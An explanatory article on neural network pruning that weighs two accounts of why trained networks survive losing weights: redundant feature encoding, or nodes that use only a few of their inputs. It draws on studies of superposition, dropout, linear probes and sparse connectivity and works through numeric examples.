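# Distributed and redundant feature encoding in deep networks: what pruning experiments say about how many inputs each feature needs

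## Features, incoming weights and what pruning removes

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called nodes. Each node takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by the weight, or strength, of the connection it arrives on, adds the products and passes a single number to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. Pruning means removing weights or whole nodes, usually after training. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, and researchers also do it to find out what a network depends on.

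Trained networks often keep working after losing half or more of their weights. This could be because each node receives every piece of information through many connections, so the remaining ones still deliver it. Or each node may have used only a few of its connections to begin with, so pruning mostly removed ones that did nothing.

### What a node computes

A node with n inputs x₁ to xₙ has n incoming weights w₁ to wₙ, the counterparts of synapses in a brain, and one further adjustable number, the bias b. Its output is

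y = h(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where h is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a node outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, or zero if that total is negative. It has three inputs, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the output is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. Removing the third connection by setting its weight to zero lowers the output to 0.5. Removing the first connection instead makes the total −0.5, so the output is zero. The effect of removing a connection therefore depends on the remaining terms as well as the removed one, because together they determine whether the total is positive.

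### Features and the nodes that carry them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that later computations use, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define satisfactorily and worked with three provisional definitions. They generally treat a feature as a direction. When the feature is present, the nodes of a layer take on a characteristic pattern of values, scaled by the feature's strength, and the patterns of several features add together.

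The simplest scheme gives each feature its own node. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted this local representation with a distributed one, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many nodes and each node is part of many patterns. They trained a small network to turn 20 three-letter strings into arbitrary "meanings" through 20 middle nodes, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Then they removed one middle node at a time. Typically the network became slightly less reliable on several words, and no single word was lost. It failed 140 times in 10,000 tests with a node missing. If each word had depended on its own node, each removal would have eliminated one word in 20, causing about 500 failures if the tests covered the words evenly.

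Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, points out that "distributed" covers more than one arrangement. A network can represent a red square by combining a feature for red with a feature for square, which Olah calls composition. It can also represent more features than it has nodes by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) likewise classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation.

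Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate superposition with three features on two nodes. Let the features A, B and C have these patterns, which point 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two nodes apply no nonlinearity here, so their values can be negative. A later node can detect B by using B's own pattern, −0.5 and 0.87, as its incoming weights. When B alone is present, the detector's sum is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. When A alone is present, the sum is −0.5, and C alone also gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. A ReLU turns both negative sums into zero, so the detector is exactly right in all three cases. But if all three features are present at full strength, their patterns cancel to (0, 0), the same values the nodes have when no feature is present. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

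The same example shows that a distributed feature need not be redundant: B is spread across two nodes, but the detector needs one of them to work. If an experimenter prunes the detector's first weight, the sum becomes 0.75 for B, 0 for A and −0.75 for C, so the detector still works but responds more weakly. If the experimenter prunes the second weight instead, the sum is 0.25 for both B and C, and the detector can no longer tell them apart.

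A node that responds to several features does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues consider two features with a node each, and rotate both features' directions by 45 degrees. Both nodes now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so they do not overlap.

### The choices in a pruning experiment

A pruning curve plots a network's performance against the fraction of the network removed. Its shape depends on several of the experimenter's decisions, including how to choose what to remove. The choice can be random, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) recommends random pruning as a control for more principled methods. Selected pruning ranks the candidates by a score and removes the lowest first. The usual score for a weight is its magnitude (absolute value). Scores that take more computation use derivatives to estimate how much the network's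 error would grow without the weight.

The experimenter can also prune all at once or in steps. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) defines one-shot pruning as a single cycle of pruning and retraining, and iterative pruning as several such cycles. In work on large language models, however, "one-shot" often means pruning without the traditional retraining.

Refitting is any adjustment of the remaining weights after pruning, from simple rescaling to full retraining. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, explains that the old values of these weights need not be the best ones after pruning, and that retraining usually recovers much of the lost accuracy. This helps engineers, but it makes it harder to tell what the original network used, because a retrained network may have learned to obtain a feature through connections that did not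 carry it before.

The remaining choice is whether to prune weights or nodes. Deleting a node removes its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights. Each outgoing weight is an incoming weight of a node in the next layer, so every node connected to it there loses one input.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five nodes and one output has 10 + 25 + 5 = 40 weights. Pruning 20% of the weights removes 8 of them. Pruning 20% of the hidden nodes, one from each layer, leaves 8 + 16 + 4 = 28 weights, a 30% reduction, but each surviving node in the second hidden layer loses only one of its five incoming weights, or 20%. The gap widens in larger networks. Deleting half the nodes of every hidden layer removes three quarters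 of the weights between hidden layers, but each surviving node fed by another hidden layer loses only half its incoming weights. Anyone comparing weight-pruning and node-pruning experiments has to check whether the axis shows the fraction of weights or of nodes removed.

Random weight pruning and node deletion do different damage even when they remove the same fraction of each surviving node's inputs. Weight pruning removes a different random sample of inputs from each downstream node, while node deletion removes the same inputs from all of them. Suppose a single node carries some feature. Pruning half the weights at random disconnects the feature from about half of the downstream nodes that use it. Deleting half the nodes at random has a 50% chance of disconnecting it from all of them and otherwise disconnects it from none.

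Deleting a node can also do harm unrelated to features. If a node always outputs 2 and a downstream node weights that output by 0.3, the first node conveys no information, but deleting it lowers the downstream node's sum by 0.6. Lastrucci and colleagues' procedure avoids this by adding such constants to the downstream nodes' biases before removing the node.

### Two readings of the same result

Researchers have used pruning to learn what a network relies on since at least 1989, when Mozer and Smolensky published *Skeletonization*. They defined a node's relevance as the network's error without the node minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every node, so they estimated it from the derivative of the error with respect to an imaginary gate on the node's output.

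In one test, four inputs A to D had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the right answer, so A alone was enough to solve the task. The trained networks still gave A, B and C sizeable weights, averaging 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83. Relevance was 5.36 for A and almost zero for the others, so a large weight does not show that the network needs the input. In another test, the task was to sort toy trains into two classes by seven properties, most of them partly informative, and the trained network used nearly all of them. Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant inputs one by one, retraining as they went, and each of 100 runs ended with one of the two pairs of properties that are enough to classify the trains. Random removal would have succeeded 9.5% of the time.

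They also found, to their surprise, that removing a hidden node in their simulations often did no serious harm, even without retraining. Conventional wisdom held that a network with spare hidden nodes would use all of them, and they took this result as a sign that the network was not spreading its solution over all the hidden nodes. But a solution spread redundantly over all of them would also survive the loss of a node. If two nodes carry the same information and either is enough, removing one does little harm, so each looks as irrelevant as a node that does nothing.

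Three numbers describe the alternatives precisely. A node has n incoming weights. Let k be the number of its inputs that are carriers of a given feature, meaning that they bear the feature and the node uses them. The needed number, t, is the smallest number of carriers with which the node still responds correctly. Treating carriers as interchangeable is a simplification, as the detector for B showed.

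On the redundancy reading, networks tolerate pruning because k is well above t. For example, a node might have 1,000 incoming weights, 600 of which carry some feature, when any 100 of those would be enough. Randomly pruning half the weights removes about 300 that carry the feature but leaves about 300 others, three times the number needed.

On the subset reading, k is far below n. The node might use 20 of its 1,000 inputs for the feature, and perhaps few of the rest for anything. Training started with every connection in place, and many never acquired a function. Selected pruning can then remove hundreds of weights without removing any that carry the feature, provided the score ranks those near the top.

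A node can use few of its inputs and still have more carriers than it needs, as when n = 1,000, k = 20 and t = 5.

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, set the two possibilities side by side by asking when a weight can go without any effect. They considered an output node that reads a layer of hidden nodes:

z = a₁h(W₁·X) + a₂h(W₂·X) + a₃h(W₃·X) + …

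X is the list of inputs, Wᵢ is the list of incoming weights of hidden node i, and aᵢ is the weight from that node to the output z. Suppose there are three hidden nodes with ReLUs, and let X = (3, 1), W₁ = W₂ = (1, −1) and W₃ = (1, 2). The hidden nodes output 2, 2 and 5. If a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 1.5 and a₃ = 0, then z = 1 + 3 + 0 = 4.

Removing node 3 does not change z for any input, because its outgoing weight is zero. Node 2 is a duplicate of node 1, and deleting it alone drops z from 4 to 1. If the experimenter also adds its outgoing weight to that of node 1, making a₁ = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, then z = 2 × 2 = 4 again. This works for every input, since nodes 1 and 2 always agree. Srinivas and Babu call this adjustment "surgery". When they left it out on a small network with 20 hidden nodes, their method failed completely. Pruning a duplicate is therefore harmless only if the experimenter refits the remaining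 weights or if the next stage of the network works as well with z = 1 as with z = 4, which is what it means for the needed number to be low.

Real nodes are seldom exact duplicates, so Srinivas and Babu bounded the error for near ones. Removing node j and adding its outgoing weight to that of node i changes z by aⱼ times the difference between the two nodes' outputs. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most the difference between the two weighted sums, (Wᵢ − Wⱼ)·X. That is in turn no larger than the length of Wᵢ − Wⱼ times the length of X. Squaring, and dropping the factor for X because it is the same for every pair, gives the score

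s = aⱼ² × ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖²

and the method removes the node with the lowest score first. The score is zero if the outgoing weight is zero, and also if the two nodes have identical incoming weights. In between, it trades one against the other. A node with an outgoing weight of 1.5 and a near-duplicate at distance 0.1 scores 0.0225. So does a node with an outgoing weight of 0.1 whose nearest neighbor is at distance 1.5. One is almost a copy and the other almost idle, and the procedure ranks them equally.

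Srinivas and Babu tried the method on a network for recognizing handwritten digits, pruning a layer of 500 nodes. The intact network was right 99.06% of the time. With 400 nodes removed, accuracy was 98.47% when they chose nodes by their score, 97.60% when they chose by the magnitude of the weights, and 92.07% when they chose at random. Most of the layer was dispensable, but a node can score low because it is a near-copy of another or because it is close to idle, and these figures don't show how many of the 400 nodes were of each kind.

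## The redundancy reading: each feature arrives through many inputs

As the detector for B showed, a feature can be spread over several nodes without being redundant, because the next layer may need all of them. Suppose a layer has to pass on two numbers, a and b. One node outputs a + b and another outputs a − b. A later node can obtain a by adding the two outputs and halving the result. Both inputs carry a, and the later node needs both, so the number of carriers k and the needed number t are both 2. If each node outputs a instead, k is still 2 but t is 1. The later node can then lose either input and still obtain a, but the layer no longer transmits b.

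If a third node outputs b, alongside a + b and a − b, any two of the three outputs are enough to work out a and b, so both numbers survive the loss of any one node. Engineers call such schemes error-correcting codes and use them to protect data on disks and radio links. Keeping a spare copy of each number would take four nodes instead of three.

On the redundancy reading, trained networks have this safety margin for most features, with k well above t. The margin could develop because nodes may drop out during training and because features that share nodes interfere with one another.

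### Protection against random losses

Dropout is a common training method that sets the outputs of a random fraction D of a layer's nodes to zero, with a fresh draw at every training step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treated each dropout layer as a noisy channel and asked how much information can pass through N of them in a row. Let C be the amount a layer can carry without dropout. If the network uses no redundancy, every dropout layer destroys a fraction D of whatever reaches it, and the capacity after N layers is about

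C(1 − D)^N

With an error-correcting code it is about

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. For ten layers and a dropout rate of 20%, the capacity is 0.11C without redundancy and 0.8C with it. At a dropout rate of 50%, it is 0.001C without redundancy and 0.5C with it.

The formula for the error-correcting code includes only one layer's worth of loss because the network avoids further losses by sending less information to begin with. In the example above, three nodes carry only two numbers, a and b. If dropout removes one node, the next layer can recover a and b from the other two and compute all three outputs again. Both numbers therefore survive any number of layers, even though dropout removes a third of the nodes at each one. If the three nodes carried unrelated numbers, two would remain after one layer and 1.33 on average after the next. Real dropout would sometimes remove two of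 the three nodes, but in a code that spans hundreds of nodes the fraction lost stays close to D.

The next layer also has to detect which nodes are missing. Marshall and Kirchner's proof assumes that working nodes never output exactly zero, so a zero always marks a dropped node. ReLU nodes often output zero, which makes detection harder in a real network. The proof covers a single dropout layer, and the claim about N layers also assumes that the network can repair the losses at each step. Training can produce a network that does this in at least one simple case. Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer.

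To look for redundancy in other trained networks, Marshall and Kirchner recorded a layer's outputs for many inputs and computed their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each node and the covariance of each pair. Its eigenvalues measure how much the outputs vary along perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variation. Suppose 100 nodes carry ten independent signals, each copied onto ten nodes, and every node has a variance of 1. Then ten eigenvalues equal 10 and the other 90 are zero. If the 100 nodes carry 100 independent signals instead, every eigenvalue is 1. Marshall and Kirchner therefore took a steep fall in the eigenvalues as a sign of redundancy.

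In real networks, the eigenvalues fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^α. With α = −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = −2 it has a hundredth. In a network trained to compress and reproduce images, α was slightly below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and at or below −1 at the end. Marshall and Kirchner concluded that the network had some redundancy, mainly in its early and late layers. In the language model GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 throughout, which suggests less redundancy. Training the image network with more dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall more steeply. In the later layers, the drop also came closer to a sudden step, as in the example with ten copies of each signal.

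However, idle nodes can produce the same eigenvalues. If ten nodes each carry a separate signal with a variance of 10 and the other 90 do nothing, there are again ten eigenvalues of 10 and 90 of zero. A steep fall in the eigenvalues shows that a layer carries fewer independent signals than it has nodes, which fits both readings. The effect of dropout is better evidence for redundancy, because a network that concentrated its signals on a few nodes would perform badly when dropout removed them.

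If dropout makes networks store features redundantly, they should have room for fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found such a reduction. They trained small networks on three tasks, each of which was to decide whether the number of ones among four input bits was odd or even. The hidden layers had 16 to 128 nodes, and the dropout rates ran from 0 to 90%. To estimate how many features a layer represented, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns at a time. If pattern i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activation, the number of effective features is

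F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten patterns with equal shares give F = 10. If one pattern has a share of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, F is about 1.65.

Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%. Bereska and colleagues propose that it forces each feature to occupy several nodes, so fewer features fit and the network discards the less essential ones. This would explain why the wider networks, which had spare capacity, lost a smaller share of their features. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may simply have learned less. Bereska and colleagues did not count the nodes that carried each feature, and they describe the finding as preliminary.

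### Protection against interference

A network trained without dropout may still need redundancy if its features share nodes. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at any time, and has to compute, for later layers, which pairs of features are on together. A single node can do this for one pair by computing their logical AND, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. But with one node per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 nodes.

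Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a large enough problem needs far fewer nodes if the pairs of features share them. In their construction, each node has a bias of −1 and incoming weights of 1 from a random subset of the features and 0 from the rest. Its output is therefore positive whenever at least two features in its subset are on. A readout averages the outputs of all the nodes whose subsets contain both A and B, and this average is used to tell whether both are on.

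For example, let there be 10,000 nodes, and let each subset include any given feature with a probability of 5%. About 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 subsets then contain both A and B. The readout for this pair behaves as follows:

- If only A and B are on, all 25 nodes output 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the average is 1.
- If only A is on, all 25 output 0.
- If A and some third feature C are on, the correct answer is 0. But about 5% of the 25 nodes also receive C, and these output 1, so the average is about 0.05.
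- If A, B and C are all on, the nodes that receive C output 2, and the average is about 1.05.

Treating any average above 0.5 as a yes gives the right answer in all four cases. In the proof, each node includes a given feature with probability log²m/√d, for m features and d nodes. Each pair then has about log⁴m nodes in its readout, and a third feature disturbs a fraction of about log²m/√d of them, which shrinks as the layer gets wider.

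Averaging matters because each node is shared by so many pairs. A readout that used only one node would give a false yes whenever A was on together with any other feature C in that node's subset, which contains about 5% of the features. If the readout averages five nodes, C causes a false yes only if at least three of them receive it, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. With 25 nodes, at least 13 would have to receive C, which practically never happens. The number of nodes needed, t, depends on how many errors the network can tolerate. Some of the 25 nodes may look like spares but are needed to suppress interference. Any nodes beyond t provide a margin against deletion, since the readout can still average over the rest if a few are lost at random.

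The theorem does not show that networks of ordinary size can work this way. As Shi and colleagues point out, the required width grows with the eighth power of log m, and for a million features that factor alone is about 25 billion.

The same reasoning applies to circuits, which are small networks that each do one job. A designer can pack many circuits into a larger network by copying each circuit node onto several nodes of the larger network. Suppose each circuit node has S copies, and any two nodes from different circuits share at most one node of the larger network. If the larger network averages the S copies, an unrelated circuit node can add at most 1/S of its own value to the result. With S = 10, three active unrelated nodes, each as strong as the signal, can change the result by at most 0.3 times the signal, whereas with S = 1, a single one sharing the same node could change it by as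 much as the signal itself.

Spreading each circuit node across a larger group of network nodes leaves room for fewer circuits. If any two groups can share at most one network node, each pair of network nodes can belong to only one group. A hundred network nodes form 4,950 pairs, so they can hold at most 110 groups of ten, which use 45 pairs each, or 495 groups of five, which use 10 pairs each. Every connection that lets a signal through also lets interference through, which is another reason to keep groups small. The best design therefore represents each feature with more than one network node, but far fewer than the n nodes in the layer.

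### What training produces

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that training can produce something similar. They divided 16 inputs into eight separate pairs and trained a network to output yes if both inputs in any pair were on. The network had one hidden layer of 16 nodes and a single output. Eight hidden nodes, one for each pair, could have done this without interference.

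Training instead gave each pair several nodes. The paired inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to the same six hidden nodes, each of which computed their AND. The pair 9 and 13 had four such nodes, and another pair had five. The groups overlapped, so a single node could serve four pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs and shared only two nodes, so turning both on pushed the output toward yes less strongly than turning on 3 and 11. Other hidden nodes, with negative weights to the output, helped cancel that smaller push. One of the 16 hidden nodes did almost nothing.

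Adler and colleagues call this arrangement feature channel coding. They suggest that training produces it because there are many more ways to assign features to overlapping groups of nodes than to separate single nodes. If so, redundancy can arise even when the network doesn't need it.

A further experiment gives rough values for k and t. The networks had 32 inputs and hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 nodes, and had to output yes if all four inputs in any group were on. There were 2 to 64 groups. For each group, Adler and colleagues counted the hidden nodes that had positive weights from all four inputs and a positive weight to the output. With 64 hidden nodes and only four groups, there were about 14 such nodes per group, whereas random signs would have produced about two. The count fell as the number of groups increased, and errors began to appear when it dropped below about 1.5 to 2.

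Adler and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of space. About half the hidden nodes have positive weights to the output, and about half of each node's incoming weights are positive. In a network with 32 hidden nodes, that leaves 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights for the groups to use. Each node that serves a group uses four of them, so there is room for 64 assignments of a node to a group, or two per group when there are 32 groups.

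On these figures, a lightly loaded network has about 14 carriers per feature when about two would be enough, as the redundancy reading predicts. But the two numbers come from networks trained separately on different problems. A network that learned with 14 carriers may have set its weights and biases so that its output needs the combined input of more than two of them. Deleting carriers from that network would show how many it needs. The count also uses the signs of the weights but ignores their sizes.

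Whether a network spreads its features out can depend on how training penalizes errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 hidden nodes to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. When training minimized the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When it minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 about equally well. Each input then used five to seven hidden nodes, and each node served 10 to 12 inputs.

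To check that these groups of nodes identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the values that one input produced on its group and placed them on another input's group. The network's largest output then always belonged to the second input. They also built similar networks by hand with different group sizes, and groups of five nodes worked best. At least some of the extra nodes therefore improve accuracy, and removing them may harm the network.

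Training can spread features even more widely. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, the same problem that Hänni and colleagues solved by construction. In the trained network, every hidden node contributed to every output. Newgas calculates that this is more efficient than the theoretical constructions at low sparsity, when many inputs are on at once. Each feature then has all n nodes as carriers, so k = n. But t could be just as high, as the example with a + b and a − b showed.

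Evidence that large networks use this kind of protection is less direct. If a network corrects errors, a small disturbance to a layer should have little effect on the final output. Hänni and colleagues point to experiments on the language model GPT-2 small that found this pattern, and call them weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later disturbance experiments, which suggest that large language models correct errors in individual features.

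### Random subsets of a trained layer

The most direct evidence for redundancy in full-sized networks comes from experiments that keep only a random part of a layer. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied the last hidden layer of several image-recognition networks, including ResNet50, which has 2,048 nodes in that layer. They left the trained network unchanged, picked 20% of the nodes (about 410) at random, and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the outputs of those nodes alone. The probe's task was to classify images from CIFAR10, a set of small images of ten kinds of objects. Its accuracy was within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all 2,048 nodes.

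The result hardly depended on which nodes they picked. Five random subsets of the same size gave nearly the same accuracy, so the information was not concentrated in a few special nodes. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy and measure it as

DR = 1 − f/n

Here n is the number of nodes in the layer, and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen nodes that reach, on average, a chosen fraction δ of the full layer's performance. If δ is 0.9 and 205 of 2,048 nodes are enough, DR is 0.9, meaning the experimenter can discard 90% of the nodes.

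The table gives DR for δ = 0.9 in six networks. CIFAR100 has 100 classes of images, Flowers has 102 and Pets has 37.

| Network | Nodes in layer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
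| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

On CIFAR10, every network must keep between about 100 and 205 of the layer's nodes, although the largest layer is more than ten times as wide as the smallest. Tasks with more classes generally need more nodes. ResNet50 can lose 90% of the layer on CIFAR10 but only 20% on Flowers. A layer that looks highly redundant on an easy task may therefore have few spare nodes on a task that depends on finer distinctions.

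Average accuracy can also hide losses in particular classes. Nanda and colleagues found that when using fewer nodes reduced accuracy, it did so mainly for a few classes. Some of the features that separate those classes may have been carried by only a few nodes, even though most features were carried by many.

Redundancy also depended on width. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with fewer nodes in the last hidden layer, DR declined, and a version with only eight nodes needed nearly all of them. Redundancy stayed about the same, though, when they trained ResNet50 with dropout rates from 10% to 80%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dropout makes networks redundant. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a layer of 2,048 nodes may have so much room that it becomes redundant regardless of dropout. That would also fit Bereska and colleagues' finding that dropout affected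 wider networks less.

The main limit of these experiments is that every subset got its own newly trained probe. This is a form of refitting, which can reveal information that the network itself does not use. Suppose ten nodes all output the value of some feature, but the next node gives a weight of 1 to one of them and zero to the other nine. A new probe can read the feature from any of the ten, so the feature looks highly redundant. Yet only one of the ten is a carrier, and deleting it would stop the network from using the feature.

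A probe can even find features in a layer that has learned nothing. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable linear readout can extract the AND of every pair of input features. They warn that successful probing may be weak evidence that a network relies on a feature, because later nodes don't have to use any of these ANDs.

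## The subset reading: each node uses only a few of its inputs

A probe can find a feature in hundreds of nodes even if the next layer takes it from only a few. On the subset reading, this is normal in a trained network, and pruning mostly removes weights that nodes do not use. Those weights are usually not zero, so the reading needs an explanation of how a weight can remain nonzero after training without doing anything useful.

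### Weights that do no useful work

Training normally starts from random weights, because nodes with identical weights would all learn the same thing. A common choice for ReLU networks is to draw each incoming weight from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a typical weight is about 0.045. At each step, training changes the weight from input i in proportion to δxᵢ, where δ measures how the error responds to a change in the node's weighted sum. If xᵢ is unrelated to the error, these changes are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel, so the weight stays near its random starting value. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which reduces these leftover weights but may not remove them before training ends.

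A small weight left over from initialization does little harm. Suppose 20 of a node's 1,000 weights have grown to 0.5, and the other 980 still have a variance of 0.002. When the 20 useful inputs all equal 1, they contribute 10 to the sum. If the other inputs vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of √(980 × 0.002) = 1.4. Removing one leftover weight hardly changes that figure, so training only weakly pushes each one toward zero. Pruning all 980 would remove 98% of the node's incoming weights and make its response more accurate. Whether the small weights in real networks are leftovers of this kind depends partly on whether the same weights were small before training, a comparison discussed with the experiments on network width.

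Useless weights need not be small, as Mozer and Smolensky found with an input that had a sizeable weight but almost no relevance.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes another source of useless weights. Some effective weights, called interference weights, exist only because features share nodes. In the earlier example with three features on two nodes, the detector for B has an effective weight of 1 from B and −0.5 from each of A and C. The weights from A and C don't help detect B, but they can't both be zero unless both of the detector's incoming weights are zero, and then it couldn't detect B either.

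Olah and colleagues studied them in a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 nodes and then tries to recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, each present 2% of the time, and W is a 20 × 100 table of weights. The product U = WᵀW holds the 10,000 effective weights between features. Ideally, the 100 weights from each feature to itself would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be zero, but 20 nodes are too few for that. U can have at most 20 non-zero eigenvalues. If each feature's weight to itself is 1, the eigenvalues add up to 100, so their squares add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squares of all the entries of U add up to the same total. The 100 useful weights account for 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900. Their typical size is therefore at least √(400/9,900), or about 0.2.

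Olah and colleagues trained this network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Longer training gave the interference weights more structure, but they still did not match between the two networks. In a more complicated network, with 128 features on 16 nodes, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them cleanly. Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and have low confidence in them.

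However, interference weights connect features, while pruning removes connections between nodes. The detector for B has one useful effective weight and two interference weights, but all three come from the same two incoming weights, so the detector stops working if its second incoming weight is removed. Superposition explains how a node can respond slightly to thousands of features irrelevant to its function, but this does not imply that most of its incoming weights are dispensable.

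### How few inputs can be enough

The subset reading also needs a network to work well when each node uses few inputs. The best-known theory on this point comes from neuroscience. Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, considered a layer whose nodes each receive K inputs, chosen at random from N, and asked which K gives the richest representation. They measured richness by the dimension of the layer's activity:

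dim = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so ten equal eigenvalues and 90 zeros give a dimension of 10. If M nodes all vary by the same amount, the formula becomes

dim = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation between two nodes. Anything that makes nodes resemble each other lowers the dimension.

Very small and very large values of K can both do this. With K = 1 and 50 inputs, there are only 50 different nodes to be had, and the rest are duplicates. With K = 40, any two nodes share at least 30 inputs. A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Let there be 50 independent inputs, normally distributed around zero, and 2,000 nodes, roughly as in the part of a fruit fly's brain that learns about smells. Each node outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sums of two nodes have a correlation of ρ, their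 outputs have a correlation of (2/π)arcsin ρ. Averaging the square of this over all possible overlaps gives the following dimensions:

| Inputs per node (K) | All weights +1 | Weights randomly +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 |
| 3 | 102 | 111 |
| 4 | 95 | 112 |
| 7 | 66 | 114 |
| 25 | 9 | 114 |
| 50 | 1 | 114 |

If all weights are positive, three inputs per node are best, and nodes that receive every input are identical. If the signs are mixed, extra inputs do no harm, but going from four inputs per node to all 50 raises the dimension by less than 2%.

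In Litwin-Kumar and colleagues' more realistic models, the dimension peaked near the anatomical counts of about four inputs for cerebellar granule cells and about seven for the fly's Kenyon cells, which receive smell signals. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) extends the work from random categorization to learning continuous functions. The best number of inputs was small for every task tested, and sparsely connected networks did almost as well as fully connected ones.

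Real brains do not always follow this pattern. In the locust, each Kenyon cell receives input from about 400 of 800 possible sources. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* justifies this number on the grounds that there are more ways to choose half of a set than any other fraction. But choosing only four inputs from 800 already allows 17 billion combinations, and two random sets of 400 share about 200 inputs. The number of inputs also depends on whether weak connections are counted. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, which compares wiring diagrams of fly brains, finds that fewer of the 58 odor channels reach each Kenyon cell when weak connections are left out.

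A more serious difficulty for the subset reading is that these models keep the incoming weights fixed and random and train only the next layer. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues let learning adjust the incoming weights too, dense wiring became advantageous. Learning adjusts these weights in artificial networks and probably in much of the cerebral cortex. Measurements of synapses in the visual cortex provide a separate test. The theory shows that a few inputs can be enough, but it gives no reason to expect that ordinary training will leave each node using only a few.

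### Networks trained to use few weights

To find out how a network works with few connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers that way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each word or word fragment in a text. Every layer reads from the channels and adds its results to them. Attention layers copy information from one position in the text to another, and the layers between them consist of ordinary nodes.

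Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could still do the task when every other node was frozen at its average value. They counted channels and attention values as nodes. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing the circuit while the rest of the network ran normally severely damaged performance on the task.

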